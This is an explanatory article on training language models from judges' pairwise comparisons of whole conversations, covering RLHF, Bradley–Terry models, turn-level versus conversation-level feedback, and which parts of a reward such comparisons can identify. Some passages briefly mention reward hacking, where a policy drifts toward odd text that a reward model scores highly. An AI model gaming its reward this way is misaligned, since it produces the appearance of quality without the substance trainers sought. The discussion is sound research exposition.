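# Learning from pairwise preferences over whole conversations

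## What does it mean to learn from comparisons of whole conversations?

Learning from pairwise preferences over whole conversations is a way to train a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, on a judge's choices between complete dialogues. The two dialogues in a pair start from the same prompt. The judge, who may be a person or a second language model, reads both in full and picks the better one. The judge does not score the dialogues or identify which replies determined the choice. A training algorithm has to infer from many such choices how the model should reply at every point of a conversation.

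The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In the standard version, the program receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. This works for a video game, where the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to define such a score for a tutoring session, but someone who reads two transcripts can often say which lesson went better. People could also rate each transcript with a number, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings in early experiments, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks.

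### A conversation as a decision process

Suppose a model tutors a student in fractions over five turns, where a turn is one reply by the model and the student's answer to it. The usual mathematical description of such an exchange is a Markov decision process, which represents acting step by step in a partly random world. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) defines this process for conversations as follows.

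The state xₕ at turn h is the dialogue so far, and the action yₕ is the model's next reply. The student then answers, and a transition function p gives the probability of each possible answer. The next state, xₕ₊₁, is the dialogue with the reply and the answer added. The conversation ends after H turns (five, for the tutor), and the final state is the finished dialogue. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This holds more or less automatically in a conversation, because the state contains everything that either side has written. Anything the student thinks but doesn't write is treated as randomness in her answers.

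A policy π is the rule by which the model chooses its reply: π(y | x) is the probability of reply y when the dialogue so far is x. The policy and the user together produce a trajectory, the full record of one interaction, with probability

π(y₁ | x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · π(y₂ | x₂) · p(x₃ | x₂, y₂) · …

and so on to the last turn. Training changes the π factors. It has no hold on the p factors, which describe the user.

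The final state of a dialogue contains every earlier word, so a judge who reads it has read the whole trajectory. This may not be true in other applications. For a model that uses software tools, Shani and colleagues define a state that contains the user's request and a summary of the results so far. A judge who reads only the final state must then rely on the summary.

Setting H to 1 gives the more familiar case of one prompt and one reply. One can also treat a single reply as a long decision process in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, but nothing unpredictable happens between tokens. A conversation is less predictable because someone else writes part of it.

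### From verdicts to probabilities

Judges often disagree about which of two texts is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time when comparing summaries. The theory therefore treats a verdict as the flip of a weighted coin. The preference function P(x ≻ x′) is the probability that the judge prefers finished dialogue x to finished dialogue x′. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first text, but it could equally describe one person's wavering. The probabilities of the two possible verdicts sum to one, so P(x′ ≻ x) = 1 − P(x ≻ x′). The learner doesn't observe these probabilities, only the result of one coin flip for each pair of conversations the model completes.

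The most common account of where these probabilities come from is that each conversation x has a utility u(x), a single number for how good it is by the judge's lights, and that only the difference between two utilities matters:

P(x ≻ x′) = σ(u(x) − u(x′)).

Here σ is the link function, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. The probability rises with the difference and equals one half when the difference is zero. When the utility is a sum of rewards for the separate turns, it is called the return in reinforcement learning.

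The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, uses the logistic curve σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) as the link, where d is the utility gap between two conversations. A gap of 1 gives the better conversation a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo chess ratings use the same curve, and a gap of 1 on this scale equals about 174 Elo points.

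Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the logistic link to economists' models of choice, in which a person perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks the option that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the link is exactly logistic. Other error distributions would give other links, and real judges' errors may not follow a Gumbel distribution. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, modified the model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people slip at a constant rate however obvious the choice is. Under that assumption, the probability of choosing the better option can't exceed 95%, however large the utility gap.

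Averaging the preference function over conversations extends it to policies. The win rate of π against π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Suppose tutor A gives a patient lesson 70% of the time and a hurried one 30% of the time, while tutor B always gives the same lesson. If the judge prefers A's patient lesson to B's with probability 0.8 and A's hurried lesson to B's with probability 0.4, then A's win rate against B is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. When there are many prompts, the win rate is also averaged over them. Every policy has a win rate of exactly one half against a copy of itself.

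### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to improve a model using comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is based on the utility account. RLHF ordinarily deals with single replies, so the state x is the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues, who applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, describe it in three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. Labelers read a post with two candidate summaries and pick the better summary. The dataset that the team released holds 64,832 such comparisons.
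2. Fit a reward model. This is a language model with an extra output that gives one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), with σ the logistic curve. If the reward model puts the labeler's choice ahead by 1, that pair costs 0.31; if it puts the choice behind by 1, the pair costs 1.31.
3. Optimise the policy against the reward model. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The score arrives only when the summary is complete, with nothing for the tokens along the way.

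The steps can repeat, with new comparisons of the improved policy's output. Most versions also start by training the model to imitate example answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers written by labelers, then trained a reward model and optimised the policy against it. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues still present this sequence as the standard pipeline in 2026.

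The third step needs a restraint. A reward model is an approximation, and one can trust it only for text that resembles what it learned from. A policy under pressure to score well may wander off to odd text that happens to score highly. Trainers therefore choose a reference policy μ, normally the model as it stood before this step, and charge for departures from it. The quantity to maximise becomes

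r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / μ(y | x)],

where β sets the strength of the charge. A reply that training has made twice as likely as it was under the reference policy costs 0.69β. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and so the charge goes by the name of KL penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and to keep its output close to the text the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, labelers judged only the style of a passage, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

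How much the penalty restrains the policy depends heavily on β. For a single reply, Zeng and colleagues give a closed-form solution for the best compromise, in which the policy chooses y with probability proportional to μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two replies are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by 1 in reward, the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1. When β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the worse reply effectively disappears.

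The penalty carries over to whole conversations fairly easily. Dividing the probability of a trajectory under π by its probability under μ cancels the user's factors, which are the same in both, and leaves a product of ratios for the model's own replies. The divergence between two policies over entire conversations is therefore the expected sum of their divergences at each turn, as Shani and colleagues prove. A trainer can estimate it from sampled conversations without modeling how users behave.

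### From trajectories to replies and back

People compared complete trajectories before the method was used to train language models. Christiano and colleagues report that Akrour and co-workers did so in 2012 and 2014, on small control problems where a few hand-made features could describe the reward. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games, and they used short clips instead of whole trajectories. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. They took three to five seconds to answer on average. This produced roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the work on whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human labour. Christiano and colleagues then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each moment, so that the total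 rewards of the two clips predicted the contractors' choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

When researchers applied preference learning to language, they shortened the episode to one reply. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers a passage from a book with four possible continuations of 24 tokens each, and asked them to pick the best. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues compared answers to instructions. In each case the texts were complete and could be called whole trajectories, but only because the episode ended before anybody could respond.

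When preference learning was extended to dialogue, people still compared individual replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface, built at the AI company Anthropic, in which a worker chatted with a model and chose between two possible responses at each step. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better response, while those whose task was to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. These are turn-level comparisons because the workers compared two replies at the same point in one conversation, not two finished conversations.

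In 2024, Shani and colleagues returned to complete trajectories, this time in conversations between a language model and an unpredictable partner. Their judge compares only the final states. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) also addresses multi-step problems, modeling them as a game in which two players each try to raise their win rate over all the steps of the conversation. Neither work relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, over which research on the subject divides.

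### A utility, or only the comparisons

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) distinguish two assumptions about the judge. Under utility-based preferences, each trajectory has a numerical score, and a link function turns the scores of two trajectories into the probability that the judge prefers one to the other. Under general preferences, each pair of trajectories has its own preference probability, and no set of scores has to explain these probabilities.

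The utility assumption is much stronger than the other one. A hundred conversations make 4,950 pairs, and a general table can hold a different probability for each. With a known link function, 99 utility gaps determine all 4,950 probabilities, so a trainer can predict verdicts on pairs that nobody has compared. The assumption also rules out many patterns of preference. If the judge prefers a to b with probability 73%, and b to c with probability 73%, then under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of preferring a to c must be 88%. A judge who prefers a to c 75% of the time does not fit that model, although a utility model with a flatter link function could still fit.

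No set of utilities can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose three judges rank a thorough lesson, a friendly lesson and a brief one. From best to worst, one ranks them thorough, friendly, brief; another friendly, brief, thorough; and the last brief, thorough, friendly. If a judge is drawn at random, thorough beats friendly, friendly beats brief, and brief beats thorough, each with probability two thirds. Utilities that matched these preferences would have to put each lesson above itself, even though every judge is consistent. Munos and colleagues make the same point about populations, noting that psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but that a group can have them even if no member does.

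The choice of assumption also changes the goal of training. If each conversation has a utility, the best policy is the one whose conversations have the highest average utility, and existing reinforcement learning methods can be used to maximize it. If there is only the table of pairwise preferences, there is no utility to average, and policies can be compared only by win rate. Wang and colleagues, like Munos and colleagues, therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

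## Why compare whole conversations and not single replies?

Whole conversations give a judge much more to read than single replies do, but the argument for comparing them is that a reply's worth depends on what happens after it. Shani and colleagues give two examples. In one, a user asks a chatbot something too vague to answer well, and the chatbot can either guess what she means or ask her. A question gives her nothing she can use yet, so it looks like the worse reply until she has answered and the chatbot has used her answer. In the other, a model selling cars opens with a very high price, which looks like a mistake but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

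### Where turn-level comparison goes wrong

A judge who sees only two candidate replies must predict what the user would say next and how the chatbot would respond. Suppose a vague request has two equally likely meanings. A direct answer then satisfies the user half the time. If the chatbot asks a clarifying question and then gives the right answer 90% of the time, asking is better unless the user strongly dislikes the extra turn. But picking the reply that looks complete is easier than predicting the rest of the conversation. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this habit of annotators explains why chatbots ask so few questions. They show GPT-4 and Gemini each assuming one meaning of "football" where users could have meant either of two.

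Even a correct guess can go out of date, because training changes what the model does later. Suppose the car dealer opens at $30,000 and refuses to bargain, so half the buyers leave and the average takings are $15,000 per buyer. Opening at $24,000 sells the car every time, so a well-informed judge rightly prefers it. Now suppose training teaches the model to come down to $27,000 when a buyer hesitates, and 95% of buyers accept. The high opening now brings in an average of $25,650 per buyer, so the judge's earlier preference is wrong. A judgment between two finished conversations doesn't go out of date in this way, because the transcripts stay the same. However, any conclusion a trainer drew from them about the opening price still can, and correcting it takes new conversations.

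Comparing two replies at the same point of a conversation also can't show whether a conversation that took another path would have been better, even if the judge foresees where each reply leads. For example, a student may be lost by the third turn of a fractions lesson because the tutor opened with algebra. The judge then picks the better of two attempts to help, though both lessons may be worse than one that opened with a drawing. If every lesson has a utility, comparisons at the opening turn can make up for this, provided that the judge foresees how each opening will turn out.

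When preferences are cyclic, comparing single replies can favor the wrong one. In the earlier example of the three judges, thorough lessons beat friendly ones, friendly beat brief, and brief beat thorough, each two thirds of the time. Suppose that at turn three the tutor can still make the lesson either thorough or brief. The brief lesson wins a direct comparison between the two. But if the rival policy gives friendly lessons, choosing the brief lesson cuts the tutor's win rate from two thirds to one third. Shani and colleagues therefore score a reply by comparing the finished conversation with conversations that the rival policy conducted from the opening prompt, including those that never reach the state where the reply was given.

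### Labelling a reply by what comes next

A trainer who labels single replies can reduce the guesswork by letting the conversation continue before labelling them. Zhang and colleagues did this with real Google queries for which annotators had found several different answers. For each answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. When the model asked a clarifying question, a second model replied as each user, and another model then gave the final answer. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied, and it won ties, which discouraged needless questions. If a query has three meanings, a direct answer can satisfy one user in three, while a question that leads two of the three to the right answer scores two in three and wins.

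Three base models trained on these labels scored 4–5% higher on F1 than the same models trained on labels that ignored later turns. F1 measures how well the answers given match the answers wanted. The models also became about 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a question. These gains are modest, and they were measured on short factual questions with simulated users. One fixed model supplied the final answers, so the labels measure how useful a question was to that model, and they could become outdated, as the verdict on the car price did.

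*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) evaluates each candidate reply by continuing the conversation for a few turns, with a language model playing the user, and scoring the result. This is meant to catch problems that scoring single replies can miss. For example, a model helping a user write an engaging article might produce a good introduction and then a good list of conclusions, and each could score well even though they don't fit together. The score combines success at the task with a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. In a document-editing task, looking one to three turns ahead gave better results than scoring the immediate reply, even when the immediate score used the same components. In a trial in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the CollabLLM model than with conventionally trained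 ones, and people spent 10.4% less time.

CollabLLM also offers some evidence on staleness. In its online versions, the model in training takes part in the simulated continuations, so the scores reflect its current behaviour. The online version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, beat the offline version on all nine measures across three tasks. Some of the margins were small, such as the increase in accuracy on mathematics problems from 15.5% to 16.5%. The online version also started from the finished offline one, so its extra training could account for part of the difference.

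Simulation replaces the judge's guess about how the conversation will continue with a simulator's prediction. If simulated users are more patient than real ones, the model will learn to ask too many questions. The labels also still rank replies at a single point in one conversation, so they don't solve the problem of cyclic preferences.

### How much does one exchange show?

A judge who sees only a model's first reply can badly underrate how well it does over a whole conversation. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested an agent on a scheduling problem from San Francisco's public schools. The agent had to assign one of three start times to each of ten schools, which allows 59,049 schedules. It talked with simulated principals, parents and officials, who each had a hidden utility function but spoke like ordinary people. The agent found a schedule with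 the highest possible utility in 65% of full conversations but only 17% of single exchanges, even though in the single exchanges the simulated person tried to tell it everything relevant at the start.

Single-turn tests can change the ranking of agents by underrating some more than others. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave eleven coding agents 72 software-repair tasks, with a simulated developer who revealed information gradually, and ran tests after every turn. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 31.9% of the tasks in one turn, the most of any agent, while GPT-6 Astra solved 12.5%. By the eighth turn, Astra led with 81.9% and Fable had 76.4%. Claude Opus 5 led or tied for the lead from the second turn to the seventh.

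I wouldn't rely too heavily on these reorderings, because Astra's final lead over Fable is only four tasks, and Fable's refusals of some tasks counted as failures. Statistical tests could distinguish only five of the 55 pairs of agents by the share of tasks solved on the first turn, and only five by the share solved in the end. They distinguished 17 pairs by a score that gave more credit for finishing in fewer turns. This last result seems to me the most useful of the three for choosing feedback, because the extra information came from how the conversation went, not just whether the bug was fixed by the end. A judge who reads two complete transcripts can also see which agent fixed the bug in fewer turns.

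### What people notice in a reply and in a dialogue

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, a paper on testing chatbots, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) objected that comparing single replies can't reveal whether a model repeats itself, which users dislike. They showed workers two full dialogues side by side and asked about one speaker in each. Agreement depended a good deal on how the question was worded. When asked which speaker was interesting and which was boring, 86.7% of workers agreed, compared with 69.6% when asked which speaker was more boring to talk to. These figures come from about twenty answers per question on one hand-picked pair of dialogues that clearly differed in quality, so workers would probably agree less on closer pairs.

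In the same experiments, workers compared seven chatbots and human speakers on how engaging they were, and the 28 pairings gave a ranking with no cycles. This mildly supports the utility assumption, though preferences between individual conversations can still form cycles that disappear when averaged over many conversations.

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared judgments of single replies with judgments of whole conversations. In the turn-level version, a worker chatted with a bot and chose between two models' replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. In the whole-conversation version, workers read two finished dialogues and chose between the speakers. Both versions compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three other models that the researchers expected it to beat.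 The table gives BlenderBot's win rates when workers said which they would prefer in a long conversation.

| BlenderBot's opponent | Turn-level | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% |
| A model with 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% |
| A model of the same size without dialogue training | 93% | 70% |

The turn-level column excludes the opening reply, which is usually a greeting, and counts a conversation as a win for BlenderBot if it won more of the remaining turns. Averaging over those turns instead gives 67%, 52% and 82%, so counting whole conversations raises the first and last figures and lowers the middle one.

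Whole-conversation verdicts did somewhat better on the first two comparisons, where the differences were subtle or showed up as a pattern over many replies. Turn-level verdicts were far better at revealing the weaknesses of the model without dialogue training. The gap was wider still when workers judged which speaker sounded more human, at 93% for turn-level verdicts and 54% for whole-conversation verdicts. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation than to someone who reads the transcript later. They found no method that was best overall and warned that three pairs of models are too few for a general rule.

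### The case for judging replies

Turn-level feedback is sometimes more sensitive, and it gives raters less to read. A five-turn conversation can yield five judgments, whereas a single whole-conversation judgment requires two conversations. Whole-conversation comparison also takes two stages, because someone must hold the conversations before anyone can judge them. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* points out that each dialogue can be used in several comparisons, which offsets some of this extra work.

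Smith and colleagues needed an average of 5.7 hours of workers' time for about 230 turn-level ratings, and 6.0 hours for about 320 whole-conversation ratings. Their turn-level workers had to keep up a conversation as well as judge it. A trainer who takes the earlier turns from stored conversations avoids that labour, so rating whole conversations may save less time than it did in their study.

The more serious objection is that luck affects which conversation wins. A clumsy reply can appear in the winning conversation because the other replies were good or the student was in a better mood. Suppose that one reply is better than its rival by 1 on the utility scale, and that every other turn adds an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 to each conversation. Even a judge who never errs will then prefer the conversation with the better reply only 64% of the time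 when there are five turns, and 56% when there are twenty. A judge who compared the two replies directly, and could tell what they were worth, would always pick the better one. It therefore takes many comparisons of whole conversations to learn much about any one reply.

Whether to compare whole conversations or single replies depends on the fault one wants to correct. A false statement, an insult or a nonsensical reply is bad whatever follows, and one can catch it with little effort by judging single replies. The benefits of asking questions, bargaining and teaching come later, so judgments of single replies may be consistently wrong about them. More data reduces the effect of luck, but it only makes a trainer more confident in a consistent error. I therefore think it is better to compare whole conversations for long interactions with a goal, and Shani and colleagues' training experiments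 point the same way. Judgments of single replies are still worth keeping where they work.

### Can judges handle long dialogues?

All this assumes that judges weigh the whole conversation, which they may not do. Smith and colleagues also asked workers to rate each reply of a single chatbot and then the conversation as a whole. The ratings of later replies predicted the final rating better than those of earlier ones, which suggests that workers gave more weight to what they had just read. Each chatbot spoke only six times in these conversations. If the same bias affects comparisons of longer dialogues, judges could overlook poor replies in the middle of a conversation that ends well.

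Automated judges are limited in a different way, by their training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, observe that the usual preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of conversations that differ only in the last turn, so a reward model trained on them has little opportunity to learn what makes a whole conversation good. Because human comparisons of long dialogues are expensive, the team generated pairs with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which played both user and assistant. In the worse conversation of each pair, it answered a slightly altered version of the user's request at every turn. The team then trained a reward model on about 31,000 of these pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones.

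In a test, the reward model chose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those chosen by a reward model trained without the added pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test made up mainly of single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. The result is promising but somewhat circular, since Gemini also wrote the added training conversations and no human checked its judgments. Each reply in the worse conversations was also bad by itself, so the pairs do little to train a reward model for the harder case, in which every reply looks fine but the conversation still fails.

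Automated judges still disagree when they have better evidence. In *UserSWE*, a judge model saw test results after every turn, and a reviewer model from another company could rewrite its decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of the decisions it reviewed, and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. These are not error rates, because some rewrites changed the simulated developer's next message and not the verdict. But both reviewers' most common objection was that the judge had claimed something the evidence did not support.

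## What do comparisons of complete conversations reveal about the reward?

Comparisons of complete conversations leave part of the reward unknown, even if the judge reads every conversation carefully, never changes her mind about what makes one good, and never tires of comparing. Assume that each turn is worth some number of points to the judge, and that the utility of a conversation is the total. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which parts of such a reward various kinds of feedback can determine, and which remain unknown however much data a trainer collects.

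They treat a source of feedback as a function f, which takes a reward R and returns the data that a judge with that reward would produce. For comparisons, f(R) is the full table of choice probabilities. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data can tell R₁ from R₂. Whether this matters depends on what the trainer wants to compute, which they write as a second function g. Here g(R) is the set of best policies under R. The ambiguity is harmless if

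f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

because any reward that fits the data then leads to the right policies. The same data can be good enough for one purpose and too thin for another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who wants to imitate an expert needn't know the expert's real motives, while someone who studies those motives does.

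### Moving points between turns

A chatbot that receives a vague request can answer at once, which earns 1 point, or ask a question, which earns 0. If the user's reply is clear, the chatbot gives a good answer worth 3 points, and if it is unclear, a bad answer worth 0. Suppose we now add 2 points for asking the question and subtract 2 points from either answer that follows it.

| Conversation | Original points | Points after the move | Total in both cases |
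|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then a good answer | 0, then 3 | 2, then 1 | 3 |
| Ask, then a bad answer | 0, then 0 | 2, then −2 | 0 |
| Answer at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The question itself is worth less than an immediate answer under one reward and more under the other. A judge of whole conversations responds only to the totals, so no comparison of whole conversations can distinguish the two rewards. Both rewards also lead to the same behaviour. If the user's reply is clear with probability p, the average total from asking is 3p under the original reward and 2 + p − 2(1 − p) = 3p after the move. In both cases, the chatbot should ask when p is above one third.

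This is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and co-workers introduced in 1999. It uses a potential Φ, a number for every dialogue so far, with Φ = 0 for a finished conversation. If x is the dialogue before a reply y, and x′ is the dialogue once the user has answered, the new reward is

r′(x, y, x′) = r(x, y, x′) + Φ(x′) − Φ(x).

The potential adds Φ(x′) to the reward when the model reaches x′ and subtracts it on the next turn, whatever happens there. In the example, Φ is 2 after a question and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole conversation, everything cancels except the potential of the opening prompt x₁, so the new total is the old total minus Φ(x₁). Every policy faces the same opening prompts, so their average totals all change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This also holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty depends on the policy and not on the reward.

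Many such moves are possible in conversations, because the potential Φ can take a different value for every partial conversation. Setting Φ to minus the points earned so far moves all the points to the last turn. A reward that gives no points until the last turn can therefore fit any set of whole-conversation comparisons as well as a turn-by-turn reward can.

The moves are harmless only if the trainer adds up points the same way the judge does. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, for instance by counting each turn at half the value of the one before. With p at one half, asking is worth 0.75 under the original reward and 1.75 after the move, against 1 for answering at once. Training on the original reward therefore favours answering at once, while training on the moved reward favours asking, though no comparison could have told the two rewards apart. Skalse and colleagues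 allow for discounting by multiplying Φ(x′) by the discount factor, but the judge and the trainer must still share that factor.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for six kinds of feedback, all assuming unlimited data. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level. In "noiseless" comparisons, the judge always picks the option with the higher total reward. A fragment is any stretch of a conversation. An impossible turn contains an answer that no user would give at that point, and an unreachable turn cannot occur in any conversation that starts from an opening prompt.

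| Feedback | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy? | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total of each conversation | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every prompt; points for unreachable turns | Yes | 3.7 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Points for impossible turns | Yes | 3.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole conversations | Shaping with Φ = k at every prompt, for any constant k; points for unreachable turns | Yes | 3.9 |
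| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale and points for impossible turns; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of single turns' points and keeps zero at zero | Not always | 3.10 |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole conversations | At least the scale, shaping with Φ = k, and points for unreachable turns; the full extent is unknown | Not always | 3.11 |
| Choices between lotteries over conversations | The scale; shaping with Φ = k; points for unreachable turns | Yes | 3.12 |

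Noisy comparisons of whole conversations are nearly as informative as exact scores. If we compare one reference conversation with every other conversation many times, the choice frequencies give each conversation's total reward relative to the reference's. Only the reference's own total, the constant k, remains unknown.

Comparisons of fragments can reveal much more about the reward. Suppose a judge compares two fragments, the question alone and the immediate answer alone, by adding up the points in each. She picks the question 27% of the time under the original reward (0 points against 1) and 73% of the time after the move (2 against 1), so her choices distinguish the two rewards. In their proof, Skalse and colleagues determine the points for each turn by comparing that turn with an empty fragment, which is worth zero points.

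Few people could say whether they prefer a turn of conversation to no turn at all. If a trainer compares only fragments of equal length, adding a constant to the points for every turn doesn't change which fragment is preferred, a problem that *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes. But the constant can change which behavior earns the most points over a whole conversation. Suppose asking and then answering well earns 3 points over two turns, while answering at once earns 1 point in one turn. Subtracting 3 points per turn changes these totals to −3 and −2, so answering at once becomes the better choice. Comparing whole conversations of different lengths would reveal this penalty.

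The advantage of fragments also depends on how the judge evaluates them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) contrasts a judge who adds up the points in a fragment with one who uses regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. Moving points between turns doesn't change regret, so the second judge can't distinguish the two rewards in the example even when she sees fragments. Her comparisons can still guide a trainer to the best policy, because the best replies have no regret. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that such comparisons identify the reward well enough to find that policy.

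When complete conversations start from the same prompt and the user is predictable, a judge who compares total points and a judge who compares regret will agree. The regrets in a conversation then add up to the gap between its total points and the best total available, so less regret means more points. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories partly for this reason. Its judges are simulated, and if they had compared fragments by summed points, their verdicts would have matched real people's poorly.

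### Why a judge's errors help

It seems odd that noisy comparisons should reveal more than noiseless ones. The explanation is that a judge errs more often when two conversations are close, so the error rate measures the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

u(a) − u(b) = log[P(a ≻ b) / (1 − P(a ≻ b))].

If the judge prefers a good answer after a question to an immediate answer 88% of the time, the gap in total reward is 2. If she prefers the immediate answer to a bad answer after a question 73% of the time, the gap is 1. A noiseless judge would always rank the three conversations in the same order, which fits total rewards of 3, 1 and 0 as well as 1.1, 1 and 0. The order alone may not identify the best policy when users are unpredictable.

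Choices between lotteries can reveal the gaps between rewards even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose she can have an intermediate answer for certain, or a gamble that gives the good answer with probability p and the bad one otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is one third, the intermediate answer's reward is a third of the way from the bad answer's to the good one's. Her choices would be the same if all the rewards were multiplied by ten, so they don't determine the scale.

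Comparisons reveal the size of the reward gap between two conversations only if the judge's error rate depends on that gap. A judge who picked the worse conversation 10% of the time, however large the gap, would choose the better one 90% of the time for every pair, so the choices would reveal only the order of the conversations. The logistic curve lets the trainer recover the size of the gap, but Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not. Christiano and colleagues' model includes a fixed share of random answers, but the trainer can still recover the gap by subtracting those answers first.

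To infer the size of utility gaps, the trainer must also know how noisy the judge is, because doubling every gap and halving the judge's sensitivity to gaps gives the same choice frequencies. The best policy is the same at either scale, but a KL penalty of fixed strength restrains the policy half as much when the utilities double. In practice, trainers tune the penalty by experiment, which partly compensates for not knowing the scale.

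Large reward gaps are hard to measure even when the judge's noise is ideal. The lower-reward conversation wins about 2.5 in a thousand comparisons when the gap is 6 and about 0.3 when it is 8, so a trainer would need thousands of verdicts to tell these gaps apart. It helps to compare each conversation with a third whose reward is halfway between theirs. Each gap is then 3 or 4, the lower-reward conversation wins about 47 or 18 in a thousand comparisons, and the trainer can add the two measured gaps. Skalse and colleagues' theorems assume that the trainer knows every choice probability exactly, so they are best read as a limit on what any algorithm could learn from the comparisons.

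### One free constant for every prompt

Theorem 3.9 assumes the judge can compare any two conversations, such as a fractions lesson and a request for a recipe. Language-model trainers normally compare conversations that start from the same prompt. The potential of the opening prompt then cancels in every comparison, even if it varies between prompts, so the data determine utilities only up to a separate constant for each prompt, rather than a single constant for all prompts. The judge would choose the first of two fractions lessons 88% of the time whether their utilities were 5 and 3 or −40 and −42.

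A trained reward model gives a score for every prompt, but the comparisons determine its scores only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. These constants don't affect the best policy, since the model doesn't choose its prompts and only has to do as well as possible on each. But someone who averages reward scores to find out whether a tutor is better at fractions or at algebra may be measuring only the constants, and setting a minimum score for every conversation may have the same problem.

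One remedy is to use only differences. For single replies, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference reply to the same prompt, applies the logistic curve to the result, and averages over several reference replies. The subtraction cancels the prompt's constant, which appears in both scores. The logistic curve compresses large gaps and can change which policy is best, so this isn't potential shaping, despite the name. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) goes further and makes no claims about the reward. Its algorithm estimates a reward for convenience, but its guarantees concern the probability of being preferred to a known reference policy, which the data do determine. The paper also doesn't require a trajectory's reward to be a sum over turns.

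### What carries over to new users?

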